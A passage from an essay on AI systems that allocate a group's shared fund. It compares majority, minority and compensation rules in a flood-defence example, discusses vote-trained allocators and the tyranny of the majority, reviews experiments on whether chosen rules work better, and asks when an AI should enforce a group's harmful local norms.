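| Only the riverside household pays 20 (majority norm) | 16 | 26 | 94 |
| The riverside household pays 20, the others 4 each | 25.6 | 25.6 | 102.4 |
| Everyone pays 20 (minority norm) | 64 | 24 | 136 |

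An AI that maximises total earnings would choose the minority norm. The majority norm would win a vote by three to one, but it would leave the riverside household worse off than if nobody built anything. An AI that protects the worst-off household would choose the third rule, under which all four earn the same.

Requiring unanimous consent would rule out the majority norm, because the riverside household would rather have no defences than follow it. But it wouldn't settle the choice between the last two rules, since all four households gain from both. The riverside household could insist on one rule while the other three insisted on the other, and if neither side gave way, all four would stay at 20.

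If the AI can also move tokens between households, it can do better than any of these rules. Suppose everyone pays 20 tokens and the riverside household then gives 10 to each of the others. All four end with 34. The other three prefer this to every rule in the table, and the riverside household prefers it to every rule except the minority norm.

But the power to move money also lets the majority vote to take all 64 of the riverside household's tokens. If that household could veto any outcome that left it with fewer than 20, the others could take at most 44. The choice of aim therefore matters less when every member has a guaranteed minimum, because no majority can push anyone below it.

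### The tyranny of the majority

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes, like their allocator, may serve most people at the expense of the rest, a problem known as the tyranny of the majority.

One of their replies is that the problem is less serious in their game because the poor outnumber the rich, as in most societies, so a majority vote about money will tend to favour the disadvantaged. This reply is reasonable for a dispute between rich and poor, but people with an unusual norm can be both outnumbered and poor.

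The results from their rationally trained allocator are also somewhat reassuring, because favouring the poorer majority backfired once the rich player stopped contributing. But the rich player had this leverage only because they owned so much. In the most unequal groups, they held 10 of the 16 coins. If three members instead had 10 coins each and the fourth had 2, the others would hardly notice if the fourth stopped contributing.

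Koster and colleagues also suggest changing what the AI learns to maximise, so that it protects minorities much as laws do. In the flood example, training could penalise any rule that left a household with fewer than 20 tokens. This seems the most promising of their replies, although someone would still have to set the minimum.

Finally, they want AI to help design rules and elected officials to decide whether to adopt them. They say this is not government by AI. The officials could reject a rule before it affected the public, but an elected council can neglect a minority too.

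Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original allocator, point out that designers decide whose preferences to collect and how to combine them before anyone votes. A survey of a whole town about flood defences, for example, might include hardly anyone who lives beside the river. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing the people to consult more carefully, using better voting rules, or using machine learning to help select representatives at random without bias. They also warn that a system trained on votes leaves out much of democracy, including deliberation, institutions and leadership.

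### Do rules work better when people choose them?

People may follow a rule more willingly if they had a say in it. This is hard to test, because groups that vote for a strict rule may already be more cooperative than groups that reject it.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, then voted on whether to fine anyone who betrayed a cooperative partner. The fine made cooperating the better choice for anyone who expected their partner to cooperate. A computer then randomly chose whether to follow the vote. If it ignored the vote, it randomly chose whether to introduce the fine. Participants learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had decided this.

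The fine raised cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The researchers compared people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, so the difference wasn't only because cooperative people had voted for fines.

A successful vote may have helped by showing people that others in the group wanted to cooperate. If so, a vote could give conditional cooperators reassurance that an AI's private advice often can't. But a narrow result might discourage cooperation by showing how many people oppose the rule. People in the experiment voted on a fine that could benefit the whole group, so the results are weaker evidence about votes in which one side gains at the other's expense.

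### Choosing from a menu

An AI could offer a menu of rules and let each group choose, which might be better than one rule for everyone. In Lyon, only six of the 17 groups chose the most popular rule, so a designer who imposed it would have overruled the other 11.

The menu needs limits, or a majority could still choose a rule that harms everyone else. In the flood example, the AI could first remove any rule that leaves a household worse off than it would be without defences, which excludes the majority norm. If the households then voted between the two other rules in the table, the three further from the river would choose to pay 4 tokens each, because they would end up with 25.6 instead of 24.

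Now suppose the AI adds the option in which everyone pays 20 and the riverside household compensates the others. All four households prefer this to paying by the 4-token rule, because it leaves them with 34 instead of 25.6. The AI may help a divided group most by finding an option that nobody had thought of. The mixed groups in Lyon could have benefited from such help, since they rarely discussed compensation. A system like the Habermas Machine could then help members discuss the options and word the one they choose.

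Whoever chooses the options has a lot of power. If the AI left out the compensation option, the households would vote freely and still end up with a worse result. Members should be able to add their own options, and the AI should show what each person would earn under every rule. They should also be able to vote again after a trial period, because people may misjudge a rule until they have lived under it.

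A permanent minority could still lose every vote. One remedy is to use each rule in proportion to its support, so that a household with one vote in four gets its preferred rule one year in four. But this could bring a harmful rule into effect, so it works only if the menu already excludes such rules. Frequent changes would also make it harder to learn how a rule works.

### Should an AI follow a harmful local norm?

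Some groups might want an allocator to penalise people who give more than their neighbours, or to pay nothing to newcomers. Self-government is a reason to go along with them, since members have to live with the rule and may know things that an outsider doesn't. For example, a rich family might give a lot to buy influence, or its gifts might raise expectations that poorer families can't meet. Outsiders can also be wrong about what helps a group, as in the experiment where people disapproved of giving nothing even though every contribution wasted money. And if people cooperate less under rules they didn't choose, an imposed rule may fail even if it is fairer.

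The argument against this is that the people harmed by a norm often didn't choose it. A newcomer arrives after the vote, a child has no vote, and a member of a permanent minority may have voted against the rule every time. Some of them also can't leave, such as a family that depends on the group's canal for its crops.

An AI could also make a harmful norm much more effective. When people shun a neighbour, someone may still quietly help, but an AI that controls every payment would allow no such exceptions.

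An apparent norm may lack majority support. For example, only a minority of the students Herrmann and colleagues studied engaged in antisocial punishment. An AI that learned from those students' behaviour could turn some people's revenge into a rule for everyone. Asking members what they approve of, preferably in private, would be a better guide than watching whom they punish.

Norms can also change with circumstances. In Amsterdam, how much people expected from a rich member depended on how much that member was allowed to give. An AI that recorded a norm and enforced it strictly might preserve it when the group would otherwise have abandoned it.

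The AI could accept some of a group's norms and reject others. It could let members decide how much people should give and whether to judge contributions by amount or by share of wealth. It could still refuse to penalise anyone for generosity or to cut off people who had no say. Members would remain free to criticise or avoid one another, but they couldn't use the shared fund to do it.

This would still impose an outside value on the group, and some members would resent it. Imposing that value is easiest to justify when people can't refuse the rule or do without the fund. If members of a hiking club agree to exclude anyone who misses three payments, an AI can reasonably enforce that, because the members accepted the rule and can hike elsewhere. If most users of an irrigation canal vote to cut off the families who arrived last, the AI should refuse, even if the vote was fair.
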